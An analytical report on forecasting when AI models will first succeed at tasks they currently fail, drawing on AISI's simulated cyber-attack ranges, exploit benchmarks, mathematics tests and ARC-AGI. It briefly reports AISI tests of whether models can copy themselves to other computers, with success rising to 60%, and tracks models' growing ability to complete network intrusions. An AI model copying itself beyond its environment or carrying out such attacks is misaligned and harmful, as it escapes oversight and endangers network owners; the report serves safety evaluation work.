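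Changes in training between generations affect every method that extrapolates from earlier models. PassUntil assumes that the larger model is a scaled-up version of the smaller ones. The emergence law assumes that models with the same pre-training loss have the same abilities, but that loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards, when developers train it to reason or act as an agent. Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and ability can break down completely when a task differs from the training data.

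Such predictions would give only a short warning. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, predicting a success from models trained with a half to a quarter of the compute, as Snell and colleagues did, would give 9 to 18 months' warning, and less if training methods improved.

Observational scaling laws are the easiest to apply to dangerous tasks, because they need no new training and few new evaluations. In one test, Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly as good a forecast as all 47. An evaluator could run a dozen models on the dangerous task and take their other scores from public benchmarks. If all twelve fail a hard hacking task, for example, the evaluator could use scores on easier hacking tasks to estimate when models will succeed at it. This estimate assumes that the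 hard task requires no skill that the easier ones don't test.

If a model succeeds after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, or once in several thousand attempts, a developer has good reason to expect that a somewhat stronger model will succeed without such help. Finding no successes is much weaker evidence that the next model will fail. On three of the tasks Hu and colleagues studied, even 100,000 failures per question did not predict failure in a model about twice as large.

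## Do gains on milestones forecast later full success?

Most of the successful forecasts were for tasks with short answers. AISI's cyber ranges provide a test on much longer tasks, because AISI counts both the steps each model completes and the full attacks it finishes. On one range, step counts rose for months before the first complete attack, which made them a useful warning. On two others, models succeeded sooner than earlier results suggested.

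### An equal-step forecast for "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

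Could an evaluator have predicted those completions from the step counts? The simplest forecast treats the range like the earlier 32-step example, with every step equally hard and independent. If a model completes each step with probability s, its chance of complete success is s³², and

average steps completed = s + s² + … + s³²

An average of 16 steps requires s to be about 95.3%, which gives a 22% chance of complete success. An average of 22 requires 97.6%, which gives 46%.

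Later results provide more models to check. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and with the leading American models. A chart reproduced by The Decoder puts GPT-5.5 at around 22 steps. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, and later reported 3 of 10.

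| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Equal-step forecast of complete success | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 8% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 46% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The forecast is too high in every row, though chance could explain any single row. A model with a 22% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6's zero doesn't refute the forecast. Chance is a less likely explanation for the first five rows together, which predict about 15 complete attacks in 50 attempts, when the models completed six. If the assumptions were right, a shortfall that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

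Still, the forecast was useful. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, and an evaluator using it in February would have seen that Opus 4.6 might already be close to finishing. Under all-or-nothing scoring, Opus 4.6 got the same zero as GPT-4o, a much older model that stopped making progress after a few steps.

Forecasting the first full success by extending the trend in average steps would have worked much worse. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, averaged around 11 steps, about as many as GLM-5.2 later did, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 three months later. A straight line through those two points reaches 32 near the end of 2026, but the first complete attack came in April, when the best average was only 22. The average reaches 32 only if every attempt succeeds, so the first success comes much earlier, when a few attempts finish and the rest stop short.

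### Why complete attacks were rarer than forecast

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes its three complete attacks. Its ten attempts total 220 steps, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of them. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the rise from 16 to 22 came from the complete attacks, so that part of the gain couldn't have been used to predict them.

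These numbers fit an attack with one hard step. Suppose Mythos Preview always reached step 18, got past the next step in three out of ten attempts, and then always finished. Its average would be 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 32, or about 22, and its success rate would be 30%, as observed. Opus 4.6 could have been just as reliable on the easy steps but had almost no chance of passing the hard one. In that case, its average of 16 would not have helped predict when a successor would get past that step.

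GLM-5.2's results also suggest an obstacle. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI points out that such a curve can't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for one particular step, or be unable to plan and keep track of such a long attack.

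The limit of 100 million tokens per attempt may also explain the shortfall, since Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it neared the limit. An attempt cut off at step 25 lowers the success rate even if the model would have finished with more tokens. The equal-step forecast does not account for this because it assumes that attempts end only in failure or success.

Budgets also differed between models, which complicates any trend line. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at most 10 million tokens, which was too few for any of the tested models to finish. Four other models, including Opus 4.5, had only five attempts each at the full budget, so their zeros are weak evidence.

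Even ten attempts leave a lot of room for chance. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. The rise from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview is even weaker evidence of a real difference. If both versions had the same true success rate and nine successes between them, the newer one would have six or more about 18% of the time. The step counts make a real difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview more plausible, but ten attempts per model aren't enough to tell whether the steps were equally hard.

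### "Cooling Tower" fell without a gradual approach

"Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the test's ordinary IT sections, and GPT-5.5 also failed the test, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. By May, the newer Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI.

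Results on "The Last Ones" would have been a poor predictor of performance on "Cooling Tower". If Mythos Preview had completed each of the seven steps in "Cooling Tower" with the 97.6% reliability estimated above, it would have finished the range 84% of the time. The newer version's results imply a reliability of about 98% per step on "The Last Ones" and 84% per step on "Cooling Tower". Each range's designer decides what counts as a step, so the difficulty of a step can differ greatly between ranges.

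A step count on "Cooling Tower" itself would not have helped much either, because a model stuck in the IT sections gets the same count whether or not it has the industrial skills to finish. Without attempts started beyond the IT sections, nobody can tell whether the first version already had those skills or the newer one improved at both parts.

The warning period was also shorter than the gap between model releases. Both results came from versions of the same model, and AISI concluded that a later iteration can change AISI's estimates without a new release. An evaluator who waits for the next model before retesting could miss such a change.

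### Later results, on a harder range

By the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model reported to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in one attempt in ten. Four closed models had already finished it. Only a month before Kimi K3's result, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps. The two models come from different developers, so the improvement is a trend among open-weight models and not the progress of one model family.

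AISI meanwhile built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The reasoning that gives an upper bound on the success rate after a run of failures also gives a lower bound after a run of successes, which is about 78% for 12 out of 12.

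This surprised AISI, even though it had followed models' progress on its earlier ranges for more than half a year. AISI had spent five months building the new range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Some of the surprise may come from the set-up. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a fault in the simulated network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, which let them skip an early stage. AISI had also switched off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and nobody was defending the network. These conditions made the range easier than planned. If all three models faced the same conditions, though, they can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and its successors did not.

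Milestones are also harder to define on a range like this. "The Last Ones" has a planted route, so its designers could list the 32 steps in advance. On Zero Energy, the models found routes that AISI had not planted, so an evaluator working from a list written beforehand might have counted steps that the successful attacks never used. As ranges become more realistic, evaluators lose the fixed sequence that made step counts easy to interpret.

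### Other tests with partial and full scores

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 also have scores on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for a series of milestones, from making the software crash to taking control of it. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 did not reach the final milestone on any task. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

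The same pair of models shows both patterns. Kimi K3's higher step count on "The Last Ones" came with a first complete attack, but its higher partial score on ExploitBench came with no complete success. That zero is better supported than a zero from ten attempts. If the tasks are a fair sample of their kind, 41 failures put Kimi K3's average success rate on such tasks below about 7%, compared with 49% for the leading models. The partial score alone would not have shown how wide that gap was.

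CyScenarioBench, a private test from Irregular, covers longer attacks. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the test's designers study real incidents, identify the decisions the attackers faced, and build new simulated organisations around those decisions. They distinguish three levels: a single task, a path of several steps, and a whole campaign in which the model must choose among routes and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular designed the test this way because models often do well on separate tasks but fail to put them in sequence.

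At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench. The first successes came within months, all from closed models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved all of Irregular's single-skill tasks and solved more CyScenarioBench challenges than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. Irregular gives no percentages, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the two kinds of score moved together.

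Among open-weight models, partial progress came before success. GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack but solved no challenge. Kimi K3 then became the first open-weight model to solve one, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular attributes the difference mainly to reliability over long sessions. Kimi K3 kept better track of what it had already gained and recovered from failed approaches more often.

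On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of open-ended research on real software, both of these models did relevant work, but neither has yet produced a verified success. Closed models do better on Irregular's hardest tests, so the zeros are better evidence of how far open-weight models have come than of whether AI can do such research. AISI's 2025 plasmid tests found a similar gap between partial progress and full success in biology, but they cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether complete designs followed.

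*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also measures AI systems at a single point in time, but in more detail. It splits an attack into two stages and tests them separately. In the web stage, an agent looks for flaws in 15 real web applications, which contain 110 in total. In the network stage, the agent starts with access to one of eight simulated company networks, which have 156 internal computers in total, and tries to spread to other computers. The researchers gave six AI systems the same instructions and budgets. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex coding agent, did best, completing 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

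The researchers then gave the agents hints, such as which pages of a web application had flaws or how the internal network was laid out. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The hints doubled the score in the web stage, so much of the difficulty there lay in finding the flaw. But the agent still failed two-thirds of those tasks, so finding the flaw was not the only obstacle. If a later model raised its score without hints from 16% to 33%, repeating this comparison could show whether it had become better at finding flaws or at exploiting them.

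The chance of a complete attack from outside would depend on the particular flaw and network. These two percentages are averages over many different tasks, so multiplying them would not give that chance.

### When milestone gains are informative

Gains on milestones best predict later success when every successful attack has to pass through those milestones. The steps of "The Last Ones" form a planned chain, so reaching step 20 means the model has overcome most of the listed obstacles. Where there are several routes, a model can reach more milestones without getting closer to the goal, or reach the goal by a route the list leaves out. Once any model succeeds, evaluators can check the list against its transcripts and remove any steps it skipped.

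They also need a separate measurement of the hardest step, because its effect on the average depends on where it comes in the attack. Suppose a model always completes 31 of 32 steps, and its chance of completing the remaining step rises from 2% to 20%. Its chance of completing the whole attack then also rises from 2% to 20%.

| Position of the hard step | Average steps before | Average steps after |
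|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Step 17 | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| Step 30 | 29.1 | 29.6 |

The average doubles if the hard step is near the start, but rises by only half a step if it is near the end. That is too little to notice in ten attempts, even though complete attacks have become ten times as common. Starting thirty attempts just before the hard step would show the change more directly. The chance of at least one success would be 45% at the lower rate and 99.9% at the higher one.

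Forecasting full success from milestone gains requires knowing which step is hardest. A model may stall at one step when a later step is even harder. Evaluators can look for the hardest step by starting attempts at several points in the task, as the milestone method does, and repeating the search for each new model, since the hardest step for one model may be easy for the next.

Success on separate steps can still give false confidence if the model can't carry out a long sequence. Suppose evaluators divide a range into four parts and a model completes each 80% of the time from a prepared start. Multiplying these rates predicts complete success in 41% of attempts. If the model completes the whole range in only 5% of attempts, something is going wrong between the parts. It may lose track of passwords it found earlier, or leave the network in a state that blocks a later step. Progress on the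 parts would then be a poor guide to when complete attacks will become common, and evaluators should track the gap between predicted and actual success from one model to the next.

AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 may show such a gap. On 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. On the range "The Last Ones", it completed an average of five fewer steps than Opus 4.6. An evaluator who had tested only the separate skills would have expected the two models to get equally far. AISI treats the comparison as weak evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

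## How fast did benchmarks that began near zero move?

AISI's cyber ranges cover less than a year of progress, but four other well-known tests have longer or better documented histories: SWE-bench (repairs to real software), FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects), and AISI's expert-level security tasks, which typically need a person with more than ten years' experience. On each test, the best models once scored between 0% and 8%, and a model passed 50% within 19 months.

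| Test | First published best score | Above 10% | Above 50% | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2% (October 2023) | 12.5% (April 2024) | 55% (end of 2024, Verified version) | 80.9% (November 2025, Verified version) |
| FrontierMath | 2% (November 2024) | 24% (December 2024) | 87% (June 2026, corrected version), after exactly 50% in March | 94% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 26.6% (February 2025, with tools) | 50.7% (July 2025, with tools, questions without images) | 74.2% (November 2026, with tools) |
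| AISI expert-level tasks | 0% (before April 2025) | Between April 2025 and April 2026 | By April 2026 | 73% (April 2026) |

### What changed between the scores

Almost every row mixes better models with a change in the test or the set-up.

When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, fixed 2% of its software faults. They gave each model some of the program's files and asked for a repair in one go. In *SWE-agent* (2024), much of the same group let GPT-4 Turbo search the files, edit them and run the program. Better tools alone raised its score from 1.3% under the earlier set-up to 12.5%. AISI found that in late 2024 the best public scaffolds, which give models tools like these, still raised success rates by almost 40% over a minimal one.

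In August 2024, OpenAI released an easier version of the test, SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked for faults. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33% on the new one. The agent that scored 55% at the end of 2024 was tested on the Verified version and would probably have scored well below 50% on the original.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the 8% that Phan and colleagues reported in January 2025 came from models working without tools. The 26.6% came from OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and runs code. Claude Fable 5.2 also used tools to get the latest score, which Anthropic published.

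AISI allowed models released since August 2025 up to 50 million tokens per attempt at its expert-level tasks, 20 times the cap on its easier tasks. If the models that scored zero before April 2025 had smaller budgets, part of the rise to 73% comes from the larger budget.

FrontierMath's testing conditions changed the most. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in a test that OpenAI ran itself on an earlier set of 180 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may also have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power. In Epoch AI's own test on 290 problems, a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10%, although connection errors caused some of its failures. Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out of tokens.

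Corrections to the benchmark in June 2026 raised scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the corrected version's main set (Tiers 1–3) and 88% on its hardest problems (Tier 4). The previous records, set on the old version, were 50% and 38%.

Some of that rise may have come from corrections to the benchmark. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems (43%) in the main set. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, a score of 50% on the old set would mean that the model solved 87% of the sound problems, and the corrections alone could explain the whole rise. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. On the same assumption, 38% becomes 61%, which is still far below 88%. Models therefore almost certainly improved on the hardest problems, but on the main set they may have passed 50% some time before the table shows it.

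OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and solutions, so its models' high scores could partly reflect that access. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those Epoch AI had held back. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

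### What came before the jump on FrontierMath

Scores rose first on an easier mathematics test. In September 2024, two months before FrontierMath appeared, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. An early version of o1 still scored under 2% on FrontierMath, but OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, reached 24% in December.

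An evaluator watching only FrontierMath would have had almost no warning of the jump. The contest gave about three months' warning, but it could not have shown how well the new method would work on research-level problems. Better tools probably don't explain most of the jump, since Epoch AI had already let the earlier models run code.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score by a single model was lower than the share of problems that at least one model had solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of the next-best model. The record later rose to 19%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that by then different models had together solved 13 of the 48 private problems, or 27%. GPT-5.2 Pro then set a record of 31%, which brought the combined total to 35%. The next record was 38%.

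Both times, the share of problems that at least one model had solved was close to the next record score. Two cases are too few to make this a rule, but the share is easy to track. It isn't useful when no model has solved any of the problems.

### What came before the jump on AISI's expert tasks

AISI grades its security tasks by the experience they require. Models first completed apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience, in 2023. Their average success rate on these tasks was just over 10% in early 2024 and reached 50% during 2025. A model first completed an expert-level task that same year, when models still failed about half of their apprentice-level attempts.

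Models began to succeed at harder levels before they had mastered easier ones. Expert-level success also rose faster, going from zero to 73% in about a year, while apprentice-level success took more than a year to go from about 10% to 50%.

Nobody has separated the causes of this rise. AISI thinks that reasoning at length and better scaffolds probably reinforce each other, because a model that keeps track of a long problem makes better use of its tools. The larger token budget would also favour such models.

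### What forecasters expected

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, predicted even lower scores on both tests.

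Todd gives two reasons for the errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts assumed it would partly return to its earlier pace. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, like a rise from 10% to 12%. If ability improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is closer to one from 10% to 20%. On the logistic scale used for ability estimates, it is a gain of 0.7 units, compared with 0.8 for 10% to 20% and 0.2 for 10% to 12%.

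Other forecasters did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected fast progress.

| Test | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
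| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, and it was higher than Todd's later prediction for a date a year further out. But many respondents may have known about o3's 24% when they answered, so this can't be treated as a forecast from near zero. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, so expecting rapid progress on every benchmark also leads to errors.

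Forecasts were least accurate where the starting score was actually zero. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would first solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

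### Zeros built in by the choice of questions

Models scored low on Humanity's Last Exam at first partly because its designers removed questions that models could answer. They tested each submitted question on several leading models and generally sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this first filter. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero on the finished test are therefore weak evidence of progress.

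An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in 30% of the submitted set, a 20% chance on each question in another 20%, and no chance on the rest. On average, it would score 31% on the full set. The designers give it one attempt at each question and keep only those it fails. If they retest it on those questions, it would score about 9% on average, because some of its failures were bad luck.

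They then test a second model that is equally good overall but has strengths unrelated to the first model's. It scores 31%, more than three times the first model's score, even though it is no better overall. The effect is smaller with real models because they tend to find the same questions hard. Still, the first few points gained on a filtered test may come from the filtering rather than from better models, though filtering can't explain a rise to 74%.

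Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark whose starting score of zero is even more deliberate. It consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Existing models may not have seriously tried them, so the first successes could come from models that already had the ability.

Early scores on SWE-bench and AISI's tasks are better evidence of what models of the time could do. Jimenez and colleagues took SWE-bench's problems from the records of real software projects without checking whether models could solve them, and AISI graded its tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them.

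### Tests that moved slowly

Benchmarks become well known partly because scores on them rise. A developer announcing a new model has little reason to report a benchmark on which that model and all its rivals scored zero. A list of well-known benchmarks will therefore overrepresent those whose scores rose.

Even the broadest survey, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), has this problem. It covers 60 benchmarks, but any taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports to qualify, and the researchers dropped tests without up-to-date scores. They found that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart. This measure also can't show how fast scores rose from zero, because five models that all score 2% are as hard to tell apart as five that all score 98%. Akhtar and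 colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation, and note that a new kind of model can end it.

Scores on some tests rose more slowly. On AISI's hour-long software tasks, models almost always failed in late 2023 and still succeeded less than half the time a year and a half later. Success rates on AISI's tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, stayed near zero for years before rising.

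Others remain low:

- Epoch AI gave GPT-5.4 Pro a set of unsolved mathematics problems in March 2026, and it solved none.
- In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. They had not mastered it.
- Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report a best score of 12% on professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology.
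- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

The last result is the most informative, because two of the six models held the top places on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They scored high on many benchmarks but were still not good enough at the job.

But it is too early to call any of these four tests stalled, because all of the results date from 2026, and SWE-bench and FrontierMath took more than a year to pass 50%. Slow progress can also suddenly speed up. *Hurtling through 2026* describes how, in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish the video game Pokémon Red, after months of play. In June, Claude Fable finished a later version of the game in about 50 hours.

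### The base rate this supports

When a computer can grade a prominent test and the best model already scores a few per cent, the top score has usually passed 50% within two years, so evaluators should plan for this. The evidence does not support a precise probability. The four tests were not picked at random, and even if they had been, four successes out of four would be consistent with a true share as low as 47%.

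The rate also applies more to small scores than to zeros. Between the first and last scores in the table, SWE-bench scores rose by about 2.6 units a year on the logistic scale, Humanity's Last Exam scores by 1.9 and FrontierMath scores by 3.6. These figures include the effects of all changes in tools and versions. Here is how long a model's successors would need to reach 50% at the middle rate of 2.6 units a year.

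| Success rate today | Chance of scoring 0 on 100 questions | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 18 months |
| 0.1% | 90% | 32 months |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 53 months |

The last two rows would almost always look the same on the test, yet they are nearly two years apart. The calculation doesn't apply if the task needs a skill that models lack altogether.

### Physical work and secret knowledge

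Fast progress is unusually easy in software and mathematics because a computer can check an answer in seconds. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempts, and an agent can correct itself as it works. The same is true of hacking, where scores on AISI's expert-level tasks rose as fast as those on the public benchmarks. Laboratory work can't be checked this quickly, and an experiment may fail for reasons that nobody wrote down.

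Models have improved quickly at the written part of laboratory work. AISI saw the first models produce feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024, and confirmed some of them in a real laboratory. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with AI as with the internet alone. But scores on a benchmark of written protocols could rise from zero to 90% while the share of novices who can carry one out hardly changes.

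Secret knowledge is a separate obstacle. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the paper. A model can't find such a shortcut if the crucial details are classified or exist only in the habits of a few specialists. It would have to work them out again, and without experiments it might be unable to check the result.

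These obstacles are reasons to expect slower progress, but forecasters have given them too much weight before. In the survey of 421 people, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. Many doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training. OpenAI raised the rating that year. The rating is the developer's judgement of how much a model could help, and raising it didn't require anyone to have built a weapon.

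## When does a zero that persists across model generations show a real barrier?

Language models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI for about four years, while their scores on many other tests climbed. This suggests that the models lack something that more training of the same kind won't supply, because if success at the task depended on the abilities that were improving elsewhere, the score should have risen too. The strength of this argument depends on how we assume models improve, since the same run of zeros can come just before a success or long before one.

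### What a run of zeros predicts

Suppose each new generation of models has the same unknown chance q of scoring above zero, and every value of q from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. After n generations that all scored zero, the chance that the next one scores above zero is the average of the values of q that remain plausible:

∫ q(1 − q)ⁿ dq / ∫ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1/(n + 2)

After five zeros, the chance that the next generation scores above zero is one in seven. After n zeros, there is an even chance that the next n + 1 generations will all score zero, so six more zeros after the first five would not be surprising.

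This calculation assumes that models don't improve from one generation to the next. Suppose instead that ability rises by 2 units per generation on the logistic scale, which is near the low end of models' one-year gains on SWE-bench, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model makes ten attempts at the task.

| Generation | True success rate | Chance of scoring above 0 | Constant-chance forecast after earlier zeros |
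|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 6% | 20% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% | 17% |
| 6 | 27% | 96% | 14% |

The first five generations all score zero about 57% of the time. When that happens, a forecaster who assumes every generation has the same chance of scoring above zero would give the sixth a 14% chance, when its real chance is 96%.

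A zero is strong evidence of a barrier only when there was good reason to expect a success. Suppose an evaluator initially considers two explanations equally likely: the models are improving steadily, as in the table, or they lack an ingredient without which they always fail. Five zeros raise the probability of a missing ingredient only to 64%, because steady improvement would probably have produced them too. A sixth zero would raise it to 98%, because steady improvement would very probably have produced a success by then. To have good reason to expect a success, the evaluator needs some measurement of how close the earlier models came.

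### The near-zero years of ARC-AGI

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

GPT-3 scored 0% on the test in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to zero and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test. Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold over roughly the same period, according to *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025).

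Other methods did much better. The winner of a 2020 competition scored 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Together, that year's entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by similar brute force. Simple search could therefore solve about half the puzzles, so the zeros showed a weakness of language models rather than of computers in general.

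A model that scores zero on 100 puzzles could still have an average success rate of up to 3%, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the language models were improving while they still scored zero. If GPT-3's true rate was 0.5%, the rise to 5% over four years was about 0.6 units a year on the logistic scale. At that pace, language models would have reached 50% around 2029.

### The jump in late 2024

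They passed 50% in 2024. In December of that year, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet argued that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to such a score. In his account, a language model stores a vast number of small programs and retrieves the one that fits the prompt, but solving a new kind of puzzle requires combining them into a new program. Reasoning models can search for such combinations while they work on the answer.

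The best evidence for this view came later. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on the original puzzles when they could not reason or adapt during the test. If steady improvement were enough, their scores should have risen noticeably by then.

Methods other than reasoning models also got past the obstacle. Some competitors used test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on each puzzle's examples before it answers. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) traces the approach to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who were using it in 2023. The winning team scored 53.5% with it in 2024, shortly before the o3 result. GPT-4o scored 5% by itself, but in June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt solved about half of a public set by having it write about 8,000 short programs per puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples.

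Part of o3's gain may also have come from OpenAI training the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, and scored 53% at medium reasoning effort.

So the barrier was real for language models that answered directly, and it lasted through several generations of them. But it applied only to that way of using them. A user could get past it by sampling GPT-4o enough times, months before OpenAI announced a model without it.

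### Two more versions, two more near-zeros

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or require many steps in sequence. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. In May 2025 the best models scored 3%, and Chollet and colleagues treated anything below 5% as noise. The floor effect nearly eliminated the gap between the released o3, which scored 3.0%, and the brute-force program from 2020, which scored 1.6%. On the first version they had scored 53% and 17%.

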